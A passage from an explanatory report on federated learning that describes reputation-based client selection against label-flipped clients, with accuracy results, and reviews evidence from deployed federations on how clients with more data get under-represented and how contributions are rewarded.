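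*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso et al., 2025) describes SBRO-FL, a method that combines Shapley values with bids and reputation. Each client names a price, and the server chooses the group within its budget that has the highest total reputation score. The server halves a client's priority for each of the last five rounds the client joined. After training, a client's reputation rises if its Shapley value is positive, and rises more if its bid was low. Its reputation falls if the value is zero or negative, with larger penalties for repeated failures.

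Forty clients each had 250 images, and 32 of them had between 60 and 90 per cent of their labels flipped. The budget covered about four clients per round. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, including the result when the server was given the identities of the eight clean clients and drew only from them.

| Dataset | Random selection | All clients | SBRO-FL | Clean clients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
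| Handwritten letters | 78.4 | 77.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.9 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| House numbers | 66.2 | 56.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

SBRO-FL recovered most of the accuracy lost to bad labels on three of the four datasets. Its accuracy held up even when the worst clients bid 6 and the clean ones bid 14, reaching 78.1 per cent on the house-number dataset, while random selection fell to 59.4. Low bids did not give bad clients much influence, although Fei and colleagues report accuracy and not how often each client was selected. They also did not test the Shapley scores, bids and reputations separately, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

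The experiment had no clients with rare data, because the researchers divided the images at random. Such a client could do badly under SBRO-FL, which calculates Shapley values by averaging the updates in each group with equal weights, the same shortcut that gave client M a value of about −0.10 in its first round. SBRO-FL measures accuracy instead of loss, so M's value might be different. But if it were negative, the server would lower M's reputation just as it does for a client with flipped labels, and the penalty would grow with each negative value.

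### Evidence from deployed federations

Real federations lose contributions from clients with a lot of data, sometimes for reasons unrelated to scores. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that a server may close a round as soon as enough devices have reported. This favours devices with fast processors, good connections and little data to process. According to the survey, language models may over-represent people with high-end devices, and ranking models may under-represent their most active users, whose larger datasets take longer to train on.

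*Papaya* (2021) measured this effect in a production system. To avoid waiting for slow devices, the server started more clients than it needed and dropped the slowest, which often had more training examples. Model quality fell by 6 per cent overall and by 50 per cent for clients with more examples. Waiting for every client removed the bias but made training ten times slower. Letting clients send updates whenever they finished avoided the bias and kept training fast. This is the strongest evidence that clients with more data can be under-represented in practice, though it doesn't show whether their data was better or rarer. Changing the contribution score would not help these clients, because the server never includes their updates in the average.

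There is much less evidence about pay. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) quotes people who run federated-learning platforms and reports that clients and platforms do not actively consider contribution scores or incentive mechanisms. Members' specific concerns rarely fit the existing frameworks, so members have to negotiate them case by case. If that is typical, few organisations use contribution scores, so few can have lost money to a faulty one.

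The same study finds that clients with the least or worst data often gain the most from a shared model. An organisation with excellent data may therefore have the weakest reason to join, even if nobody has misjudged its contribution. It may also stay away to protect its intellectual property, since sharing what can be learned from its data could lose it more business than the improved accuracy is worth.

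MELLODDY is one of the best-known industrial federations. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), it brought together ten pharmaceutical companies, academic laboratories, large industrial companies and start-ups under the European Innovative Medicines Initiative. The project's existence shows that competitors can train a model together, but not how they shared the benefits or whether any thought the terms unfair.

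None of these studies documents a company or hospital leaving a federation, or being excluded from one, because of its contribution score. Such cases may exist but go unreported, since consortia have little reason to publicise disputes between members. Simulations cannot supply this evidence, because a simulated client leaves only when it meets a condition the researchers programmed.
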